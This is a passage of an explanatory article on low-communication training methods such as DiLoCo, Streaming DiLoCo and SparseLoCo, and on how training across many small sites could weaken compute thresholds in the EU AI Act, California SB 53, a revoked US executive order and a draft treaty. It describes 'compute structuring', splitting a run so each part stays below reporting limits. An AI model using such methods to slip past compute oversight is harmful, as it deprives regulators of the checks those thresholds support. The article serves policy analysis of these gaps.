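# Decentralized AI training across many small clusters and the oversight of computing power

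## What does oversight of AI computing power depend on?

Decentralized AI training means training one AI model on chips in many places, with many owners. Usually, a company instead fills a data center with thousands of specialized chips, joins them by very fast links and runs them as a single machine for weeks or months. But since 2023, researchers have published training methods that need far less traffic between chips. The best known is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), from Google DeepMind. These methods let groups of chips in different cities or countries train one model together over slow connections, in some cases over the ordinary internet.

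Many plans for overseeing advanced AI start with large data centers, which are few, use a lot of power and have well-known owners. Chips spread across hundreds of small sites would be much harder for an inspector to find. Whether that endangers oversight depends on how well decentralized training methods work, who could gather enough chips, and whether the rules apply to buildings, chips, companies or models.

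### Training compute and the chips that supply it

Most rules refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six comes from adding the two steps of training: for each token, each parameter requires about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

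No single chip could do that in a useful amount of time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end processors designed for AI work in data centers. Nvidia's H100 is the common standard for comparing them, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets that speed at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At this rate, one H100 would need about two hundred years to train the 70-billion-parameter model above, and actual training would take longer because it runs well below the chip's top speed.

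Developers join thousands of chips into a cluster. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. The parts are usually close together because communicating over a distance wastes time. Overseers rely on this concentration, but it results from engineering constraints that better engineering could reduce.

### Why compute looks governable

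The three main technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argued that compute is the one governments can act on most effectively. They gave four reasons.

Compute is detectable because the largest data centers cover up to several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and need permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers were in the class above 100 megawatts in 2023. According to Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 100 megawatts would supply around 80,000 households, and the largest training runs already needed well over that. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and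 that a satellite picture of the building does not reveal which computations run inside it. Learning that requires reports from the operator, who has to distinguish AI work from other computations.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A developer must own or rent chips, and the owner can cut off a renter. Nobody can withhold a published algorithm in this way. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. A chip also has finite capacity, so one user's computation leaves less for others at the same time, whereas anyone can easily copy a file.

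Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and link bandwidth. A footnote in the same paper distinguishes measuring hardware, by how many operations a cluster can perform per second, from measuring a model, by how many operations went into training it. This distinction matters for dispersed chips because the hardware figure shows whether a cluster could have trained a given model, but not whether it did. In 2024, methods for measuring training compute were still not fully standardized.

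The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These figures date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues warn that the market could change.

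Dispersal weakens some of these four properties more than others. Chips at small sites come from the same factories as chips in large data centers, and suppliers can refuse to sell either. Dispersal mainly reduces detectability, which also makes counting less useful because officials can count only the chips that the government knows about. It does not reduce the amount of compute that a capable model requires. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change how developers can combine chips, but that front-runners will still benefit from having vast numbers of them and export controls on chips should remain relevant for the foreseeable future.

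### Thresholds on runs and thresholds on clusters

A compute threshold is a figure above which legal duties begin, and it can apply to a training run or a cluster. A run threshold is measured in the total FLOP used to train a model. A cluster threshold is measured in chips or operations per second, whether or not the cluster is used for training. Governments can use run thresholds to identify models that may be powerful, and cluster thresholds to identify where such models could be trained.

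The European Union's AI Act has a run threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems but, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force. Duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the 10^25 FLOP threshold should still apply.

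California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. SB 53 also sets no threshold for clusters.

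For a time the United States had both kinds. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, required companies to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), sets three conditions for such a cluster:

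- the machines stand together "in a single datacenter";
- data-center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connects them;
- their theoretical maximum is 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, so the order's two thresholds were similarly strict.

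In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the 10^26 and 10^20 figures, raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s, and dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single datacenter. For dispersed training, dropping that requirement matters more than raising the speed. If a company had two sites, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, neither would have met the order's definition of a large cluster. Under the proposed rule, the two could have counted as one large cluster if fast enough links joined them. With a slow link, they would have counted separately under both the order and the proposed rule, and DiLoCo and related methods are designed to tolerate slow links.

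The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds in 2024. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that the proposed rule was meant to carry out, as a letter to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) confirms.

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets much stricter thresholds. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present techniques. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a level that, by their count, between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed by mid-2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need advance approval and inspectors would monitor the run. States would also have to bring every cluster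 above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared facilities and submit a register of them within 120 days. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

The draft's cluster limit backs up its run limit. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need about two years to perform 10^24, so a single unregistered cluster could not break the ban in a reasonable time. This holds only if small clusters work alone. A hundred of them working together without losing efficiency could perform 10^24 operations in about a week.

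Scher and colleagues foresaw this. Their definition of a cluster includes chips that work together over a network, wherever they are, as well as chips in one place and groups of machines whose links add up to more than 25 Gbit/s. MIRI's later post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why the institute has since added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. The draft had always banned distributed training above its limits, but its provisions were not enough to make the ban enforceable.

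| Instrument | Threshold on a training run | Threshold on a cluster | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force; amended July 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | None | Took effect January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological sequence data) | 10^20 operations per second, one datacenter, links over 100 Gbit/s | Revoked January 2025 |
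| Commerce Department rule | 10^26 operations | Over 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s | Proposed September 2024; the order behind it is gone |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval above 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents, in speed or memory | Proposal only |

The thresholds for training runs apply regardless of where the chips are. A developer who spreads 3 × 10^25 FLOP over ten sites has the same duties under the AI Act as one who uses a single data center. Moving the company abroad does not remove those duties. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Dispersal therefore affects only whether anyone would notice a breach. Detection is weak even without dispersal. Ansari observes that the EU,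 the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has set up an independent technical means of checking them.

Cluster thresholds are easier to avoid by dispersing chips, because the dispersed chips can fall outside the definition of a cluster. A company with many small sites might have had no legal duty to report them under the 2023 order's cluster rule.

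### Distributed training, decentralized training and compute structuring

Dispersed training means any training of one model on chips at several distant sites. Who directs the work matters greatly to a regulator, and Kryś and colleagues propose separate terms for two cases that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, a single organization coordinates a run across several sites. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in more than one data center. In decentralized training, many parties contribute chips and no central body coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect and its partners trained over the internet in 2024.

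INTELLECT-1 fits the second definition only loosely, since a company organized the run. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can be centralized. All copies of the model may synchronize through one server, or an organization may assign the work and monitor the machines. A fully decentralized network would have no such server or organization. New machines could join without anyone's approval, other machines would verify their work using cryptographic proofs, and the run would continue if any one machine failed. No project had achieved this by mid-2025, though some startups were aiming for it.

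A distributed run has an identifiable company behind it, which a government can fine or give orders to. A fully decentralized run might have no participant who legally counts as the developer, and nobody able to shut it down. A run threshold would still apply to the model in principle, but it could be hard to determine who was responsible for complying.

Either kind of training can be used for compute structuring, which means dividing a training job among sites or cloud providers so that each part stays below a threshold. (In banking, "structuring" means splitting a deposit to stay under a reporting limit.) Each provider would see only a modest order. Structuring can keep a developer legally under a threshold that applies to a single cluster or provider. If the threshold applies to the whole training run, structuring can only hide the breach, because the parts still add up to the same total.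 Kryś and colleagues judge that the new training methods make structuring significantly more feasible, but they do not know how likely anyone is to attempt it. They also expect large AI companies to spread more runs over several sites because a single location often cannot supply enough electricity, so doing this is not in itself a sign of evasion.

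## Why does training need fast links, and how does DiLoCo manage with slow ones?

A developer who splits a training run among several sites still has to end up with one model. In ordinary training, the sites would have to exchange data after every step, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Over slow links, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are combined, so the sites exchange data hundreds of times less often.

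### One step of data-parallel training

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter. Each number measures how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The program then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because each batch is a random, or stochastic, sample of the data.

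The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism. It uses several replicas, each a full copy of the model, and every step has three parts:

1. Each replica k takes its own share of the batch and computes a gradient, g_k.
2. The K replicas exchange their gradients and average them: g = (1/K) × (g_1 + … + g_K).
3. Every replica makes the same update, θ ← θ − η × g, where θ stands for the parameters and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

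The replicas start identical and make identical updates, so they stay identical, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. But no replica can finish its update until the averaging is complete, which involves one number for every parameter in the model.

A model with 10 billion parameters has a gradient of 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, if each number takes up 32 bits (four bytes). Sending it once over a connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), typical of a good home line, takes 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, took only about 23 seconds of computing per step, or 38 minutes per 100 steps. With data parallelism over a 100 Mbit/s line, each site would compute for 23 seconds and then wait for 53 minutes. Its compute utilization, the share of time that chips spend training, would be 0.7%.

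The INTELLECT-1 timing comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article by a research group that tracks trends in AI. It also estimates how long data parallelism would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections. The answer is about 5,000 years, on these assumptions:

- The run uses 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
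- Each update moves 671 billion 32-bit numbers twice, once up and once down.
- The connection carries 60 Mbit/s, a typical upload speed for consumers.

Each update then takes about 8 days, and 235,000 of them take about 5,000 years. The estimate leaves out computing time, so adding chips would not shorten it. It also assumes that data is neither compressed nor sent in both directions at once, and nobody would train a model this way. Epoch AI's reverse calculation is perhaps more useful. It finds that if each synchronization may take at most ten minutes, such a connection can handle a model of up to about 600 million parameters.

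Larger batches would help somewhat, because training on the same text would then take fewer updates. However, training works less well when batches are too large. The alternative is to keep the batch size the same and synchronize less often.

### From local SGD to DiLoCo

In local SGD, each replica updates its own parameters for several steps without contacting the others. The replicas then average their parameters and continue from the average. Researchers had tried versions of this since about 2010. It became widely known through federated learning, in which phones train a shared model while the users' data stays on the phones. The method worked in practice before researchers had a theory of it, and it was unclear how rarely the replicas could synchronize without losing the benefit of working in parallel.

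Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, gave a mathematical answer for a simple class of problems. Suppose K workers each take T steps and average their parameters every H steps. With H = 1, this is ordinary data-parallel SGD. With H = T, the workers average only once, at the end. For smooth, strongly convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, Stich proved that K workers still make training K times faster as long as H is at most on the order of

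√(T / (K × b)),

where b is the number of examples each worker processes per step. With a million steps, 100 workers and one example at a time, the workers could go roughly 100 steps between synchronizations, leaving constants aside.

The proof also shows why H cannot grow indefinitely. Between synchronizations, each worker trains on its own random sample of data, so the workers' models drift apart. Stich showed that their average squared distance from the mean is at most 4η²G²H², where G is a bound on the size of the gradients. Doubling H can therefore quadruple this squared distance, while a lower learning rate η reduces it. This bound should also apply to neural networks, because it does not assume a bowl-shaped loss. The guarantee about speed requires that shape, so it does not cover neural networks, whose loss has many valleys. Stich's experiment used a small classification problem with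 300 input features and about 50,000 examples.

Early results on larger networks were discouraging. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues tested local SGD on image recognition and found that quality suffered with 16 or more replicas, even when these synchronized every eight steps. In the same year, Reddi and colleagues published a more general scheme called FedOpt. Instead of simply averaging the replicas' parameters, it treats the change that each replica has made as if it were a gradient, and gives the average change to a second optimizer. (An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.)

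*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) applied this scheme to language models. Every part of its method already existed, including the second optimizer, which Huo and colleagues had used in 2020 with two replicas of a small language model that synchronized every 20 steps. DiLoCo's contribution was a combination that worked for transformers, the standard design for language models, with hundreds of steps between synchronizations.

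### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo has an inner loop, which runs separately at each site, and an outer loop, which connects the sites. One round t goes as follows:

1. **Start.** Each of the k replicas begins with the same shared parameters, θ(t−1).
2. **Inner steps.** Replica i trains on its own part of the data for H steps and ends with parameters θ_i(t). It uses AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models that keeps running averages of past gradients and sets a separate step size for every parameter.
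3. **Pseudo-gradient.** The replica calculates how far it has moved: Δ_i(t) = θ(t−1) − θ_i(t).
4. **Averaging.** The replicas exchange these changes and average them: Δ(t) = (1/k) × (Δ_1(t) + … + Δ_k(t)). This is the only time they communicate.
5. **Outer step.** A second optimizer, SGD with Nesterov momentum, applies the average to the shared parameters:

 v(t) = μ × v(t−1) + Δ(t)

 θ(t) = θ(t−1) − γ × (Δ(t) + μ × v(t))

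Here v is the momentum, a running sum of past pseudo-gradients in which older ones count for less. The outer learning rate γ is 0.7 and the momentum factor μ is 0.9.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. In the first round, when there is no earlier momentum, DiLoCo moves it by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106, to 0.894. If the next round again gives an average of 0.08, the parameter moves by 0.152. When the replicas keep moving a parameter in the same direction, the shared model moves it further than any of them did.

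Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging and the Adam optimizer for this outer step, and both did worse than Nesterov momentum. They suggest that Nesterov momentum helps because each pseudo-gradient sums up hundreds of inner steps, but they did not test this explanation.

Replicas don't share their AdamW running averages. Sharing them would triple the traffic, and it brought no significant gain in the DiLoCo paper's tests. DiLoCo does need more memory than ordinary training with Adam. It stores five numbers per parameter instead of three, because it also keeps the last shared parameters and the outer momentum.

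A replica can fill a whole site. Inside the site, the chips still exchange data at every step over fast local links, and only the traffic between sites becomes rare. In the 2023 experiments, a site was a machine with 16 Nvidia A100 chips, and the machines were not necessarily in the same region. Different sites can use different types of chip, but all of them have to complete the same number of steps before a round can end, so the slowest site holds up the rest. (Google's later Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement.)

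### The same model with H = 100

Each exchange in DiLoCo is as large as in ordinary training. A pseudo-gradient has one number per parameter, just like a gradient, so for the 10-billion-parameter model it is also 40 gigabytes and takes 53 minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s. But with H = 100, the site sends it once every 100 steps instead of after every step. The following table uses INTELLECT-1's 38 minutes of computing per 100 steps and counts only the time to send the data once, without compression.

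| Method | Computing per 100 steps | Sending per 100 steps | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 38 minutes | 89 hours | 0.7% |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 38 minutes | 53 minutes | 42% |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 38 minutes | 11 minutes | 78% |

INTELLECT-1 used H = 100 and compressed its pseudo-gradients to 8 bits per number. According to Epoch AI, its sites synchronized for about 7 minutes after every 38 minutes of computing, a utilization of about 84%.

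A larger H has a drawback that the table does not show. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the further the replicas diverge during the inner steps, the less their average change resembles the update that closely synchronized training would have made. Theory does not settle how much this lowers a language model's quality, so the effect has to be measured in experiments.

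### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. Their main experiment used the 150-million-parameter model, eight replicas and H = 500. It began with 24,000 steps of ordinary training, followed by 64,000 steps of DiLoCo in 128 rounds. To make the test harder, they gave each replica a different kind of text.

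Perplexity, the measure of quality used here, is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. Lower is better. The table compares DiLoCo with other ways of continuing training from the same starting model.

| Method | Time | Compute and data | Replicas communicate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | Never | 16.23 |
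| Data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | 1× | 8× | Every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 1× | 8× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | Never | 14.72 |

For the same time and compute, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism while communicating 500 times less. The comparison may slightly favor DiLoCo, because Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer optimizer but left the inner training settings unchanged, even though a batch eight times larger, like the one used for data parallelism, often works better with a different learning rate. The last row shows that a single replica using the same compute sequentially reached a better result, though it took eight times as long. DiLoCo is therefore faster than sequential training but uses compute and data less efficiently.

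Several variations suggested that the method is sturdy:

- **Rarer synchronization.** At H = 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the traffic.
- **Lost messages.** When each replica missed half of its synchronizations at random, perplexity rose by 2.1%.
- **No ordinary training first.** Starting DiLoCo from random parameters made perplexity worse by only about 0.1.
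- **A changing number of replicas.** The final quality depended on the total compute and hardly at all on whether the replicas were there early or late in the run.

The last result matters for decentralized training because volunteers may join or leave partway through. Douillard and colleagues also tried up to 64 replicas and found little benefit beyond eight.

These experiments were very small. The main DiLoCo run took about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/40,000 of the EU's threshold. Douillard and colleagues noted that the leading models of 2023 had about a thousand times more parameters than theirs. They guessed that DiLoCo might work even better for large models, because their replicas should interfere less when averaged.

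Large H looks less favorable in a more recent test. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight replicas, each on a single A100 chip, and simulated how well the chips would be used on home connections. The group works at Pluralis Research, a startup that develops training over the internet.

| Method | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens | Simulated compute utilization at 100 Mbit/s |
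|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 17.53 | 1% |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 18.65 | 36% |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 22.67 | 74% |
| DiLoCo, H = 1,000 | 28.17 | 85% |

At H = 500, which had done no harm in 2023, perplexity was now 29% higher than with data parallelism. The short run is probably part of the reason. Ten billion tokens made only about 19,000 steps, so at H = 500 the replicas synchronized just 38 times, compared with 128 in the 2023 experiment, which also started from a model that had already had some ordinary training. The gap shrinks in longer runs. At H = 100 it fell from 1.12 points after 10 billion tokens to 0.67 after 30 billion. But the Pluralis group also found that H = 1,000 barely harmed a model of 160 million parameters and clearly harmed models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. This is evidence against the guess that large models would cope better with rare synchronization, although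 the smallest model also trained on different text.

### Total traffic and peak traffic

With H = 100, DiLoCo sends a hundredth of the data that data parallelism does, but sends it in bursts. The link between the sites carries nothing for 100 steps, and then every replica sends its entire pseudo-gradient at once while all the chips wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), in describing earlier methods, notes that DiLoCo reduces total bandwidth by a factor of H but leaves peak bandwidth unchanged. To keep each wait as short as it would be in a single step of data parallelism, the sites would need a link as fast as data parallelism needs, which would be idle most of the time.

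In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) changed the method to spread the traffic out. Their version, Streaming DiLoCo, has two main ideas.

The replicas synchronize the model in fragments of a few layers each. Every fragment still goes H steps between synchronizations, but the fragments take turns. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas synchronize one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The formulas for the pseudo-gradient and the outer step stay the same and apply to one fragment at a time. A 10-billion-parameter model with 48 layers and three layers per fragment has 16 fragments, so each burst is 2.5 gigabytes instead of 40, but the total amount of data sent is unchanged.

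The replicas also continue training while a fragment is on its way. A replica sends its pseudo-gradient for the fragment, takes τ more inner steps, and only then uses the average that has arrived. By that time, its own copy of the fragment has moved on, so it mixes the two versions:

new fragment = α × local version + (1 − α) × shared version

With α = 0.5, the replica's own version of the fragment and the shared version count equally, while with α = 0 the replica discards what it learned about that fragment during the delay. The longer the delay, the more out of date the shared version is. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays hardly improved utilization further in their simulations.

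They combined both ideas, compressed the pseudo-gradients to 4 bits per number, and simulated how fast the link between sites would have to be. The figures below are in Gbit/s, for a 10-billion-parameter model with H = 100.

| Method | 50% utilization | 90% utilization | 99% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 104.8 | 222.3 | 471.5 |
| DiLoCo | 1.7 | 16.0 | 104.8 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, fragments only | 1.7 | 9.1 | 19.3 |
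| With training during communication | 1.7 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| With 4-bit compression as well | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The second row shows the effect of sending data in bursts. DiLoCo keeps the chips busy 50% of the time on a 1.7 Gbit/s link, but keeping them busy 99% of the time takes a link over 60 times faster, which is the speed data parallelism needs for 50%. Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the traffic, which removes most of the extra speed needed to go from 50% to 99%. Data parallelism needs roughly the link speed that the 2023 US executive order used to define a cluster, while Streaming DiLoCo needs a small fraction of it.

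These link speeds are much higher than those of a home connection because the simulation assumes fast sites, which need only 0.8 seconds of computing per step, compared with 23 seconds for INTELLECT-1's sites. A site that finishes 100 steps in 80 seconds and then sends 40 gigabytes at 100 Mbit/s would spend only about 2% of its time computing. The minimum link speed therefore depends on how long a site computes between synchronizations, and a developer who puts more chips behind one connection needs a faster connection.

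Larger models do not necessarily need faster links, though. In the simulation, when training continued during communication, a 100-billion-parameter model needed 5.2 Gbit/s to reach 99% utilization, while the 10-billion-parameter model needed 7.5 Gbit/s. Each of the larger model's steps took 4.9 seconds, which left more time to send data.

Actual training runs supported the claim about quality. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas and all three changes. The loss was 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. The replicas exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 terabytes for data parallelism, a 400-fold reduction. Synchronizing less often reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and compression reduced it by a further factor of four. They estimated that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with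 1,097 hours for data parallelism. With four replicas, the loss was slightly higher, at 2.47.

### Hiding communication on slow links

Streaming DiLoCo suits data centers with links of several gigabits per second. On home connections, communication takes much longer than five training steps, so overlapping the two hides little of the delay. When Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues added a five-step overlap to DiLoCo without dividing the model into fragments, utilization stayed at 36% at 100 Mbit/s and rose from 53% to 54% at 200 Mbit/s. Training also became unstable and failed within about 900 steps. They conclude that the fragments, which lower Streaming DiLoCo's peak traffic, are probably also essential to its stability.

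Other groups have tried to let communication continue for a whole round. The simplest method, Delayed DiLoCo, applies each average one round late, but the outdated pseudo-gradients slow down learning. To correct for this, Eager DiLoCo has each replica replace its own outdated contribution with a fresh one, but the replicas then make slightly different updates and can drift apart. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two versions of the parameters at every site. Replicas train from one version while the pseudo-gradients from the other are in transit, so the chips need not wait and all replicas still make the same outer update. In the paper's tests, with up to 16 replicas and models of up to 500 million parameters, this gave a lower loss than either the delayed or the eager method.

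The Pluralis group's method lets each replica start the next round from its own updated parameters while the previous round's averaging continues in the background. With H = 100, this raised simulated utilization from 53% to 100% at 200 Mbit/s, but worsened perplexity after 10 billion tokens from 18.65 to 19.42. The group estimates that training its 1.5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight replicas at 200 Mbit/s would take 16 weeks, compared with 29 weeks for DiLoCo.

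None of these methods reduces the total amount of data, so a slow line can still hold up training. In the 10-billion-parameter example, each site has to send 40 gigabytes for every 38 minutes of computing. Sending that much over a 100 Mbit/s line takes 53 minutes, so utilization could not exceed 71% even if the site sent data continuously while it trained. To keep up, the line would have to carry at least 140 Mbit/s, or about 175 Mbit/s if each of 16 fragments had to arrive within five steps. Sites with slower lines or faster chips have to either synchronize even less often, which lowers the model's quality somewhat, or send fewer bits each time.

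## How much further can communication be cut, and can one model be split across sites?

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one still includes a full pseudo-gradient, which has one number for every parameter in the model. Two older techniques make the exchanges smaller. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and sparsification leaves out most of the numbers. Together they can shrink a pseudo-gradient more than a hundredfold. They do not help a site whose chips cannot hold the whole model, so other researchers have split the model's layers among sites.

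### Fewer bits and fewer numbers

Quantization replaces a precise number with one of a few permitted values. INTELLECT-1's 8 bits per number allow 256 values, and Streaming DiLoCo's 4 bits allow 16. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) went down to 2 bits in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Their program sorts the values into four bins, then sends each value's bin number and a short table of the bins' averages. For a model with 512 million parameters, the final loss was 2.70 whether the program sent 2 bits per value or all 32. With 1 bit, the loss rose to 4.79.

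Sending each number in 2 bits instead of 32 cuts communication by a factor of 16. To cut it much further, a site has to stop sending a number for every parameter. With top-k sparsification, it sends only the k largest changes, positive or negative, and their positions. Larger changes tend to matter more. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3% of the values, the loss was 2.70 with the largest values and 2.98 with values chosen at random.

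Top-k alone would leave out a parameter whose changes are small but always in the same direction. Error feedback corrects this by having each site keep a record of what it has not yet sent and add it to the next round's changes. Suppose a parameter changes by 0.02 in every round, and only changes above 0.05 are large enough to send. Without error feedback, the other sites would never receive the change. With error feedback, if the record shrinks by 5% per round, the total grows from 0.02 to 0.039 and then to 0.057, so the site sends it in the third round.

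SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, adds all three techniques to DiLoCo. The inner steps and the pseudo-gradient, Δ_i(t), stay the same. Each replica i, out of R replicas, then does the following:

1. **Adding what is left over.** a_i(t) = β × e_i(t−1) + Δ_i(t)
2. **Compressing and sending.** s_i(t) = Q(Top-k(a_i(t)))
3. **Updating the record.** e_i(t) = a_i(t) − s_i(t)
4. **Outer step.** θ(t) = θ(t−1) − γ × (1/R) × (s_1(t) + … + s_R(t))

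Here e_i is the record of unsent changes, β (usually 0.95) sets how fast it fades, Q stands for quantization, and γ is the outer learning rate.

SparseLoCo drops DiLoCo's outer momentum, which Sarfi and colleagues found works badly with top-k. This may be because momentum keeps repeating the largest changes until they dominate the update. SparseLoCo's record of unsent changes seems to take over momentum's role, since it also accumulates changes over many rounds. The record is much like a separate momentum kept at each replica, with its largest entries deleted after every round. In a test without compression, replacing DiLoCo's outer momentum with this pruned version left the loss at 2.76, while removing it without a replacement raised the loss to 2.87.

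### Where the factor of 146 comes from

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers and companies trained over the internet, used SparseLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that it compressed pseudo-gradients more than 146 times. The factor follows from three settings:

- The program divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest values from each block.
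- Each value takes 2 bits.
- Its position in the block takes 12 bits, because 2^12 = 4,096.

Compression reduces a block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, a factor of about 146.

Most of the message therefore consists of positions. In theory, a better code could reduce each position from 12 bits to 7.36, which would raise the factor to about 219. However, Lidin and colleagues found that codes close to this limit took too much extra processing. The factor also depends on the comparison, and is only 37 against INTELLECT-1's 8-bit pseudo-gradients.

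For the 10-billion-parameter model from the previous section, the pseudo-gradient shrinks from 40 gigabytes to 273 megabytes. Sending it at 100 Mbit/s takes 22 seconds instead of 53 minutes. With H = 100, compute utilization rises from 42% to 99%.

That figure counts only the upload. When sites average full pseudo-gradients, the running total stays the same size however many sites add to it. Sparse pseudo-gradients cover different parameters, so in the simplest setup each site downloads every other site's message separately. With eight sites, each downloads 1.9 gigabytes, which takes 2.6 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, and utilization is 94%. With 20 sites, each downloads 5.2 gigabytes, which takes 7 minutes, and utilization falls to 85%.

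By the same arithmetic, the connection speeds in the Covenant-72B report look doubtful. Each message in that run should be about 2 gigabytes. At the stated limits of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, uploading one message would take over two minutes and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. Yet Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The numbers would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times faster than stated.

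### How well SparseLoCo has done in tests

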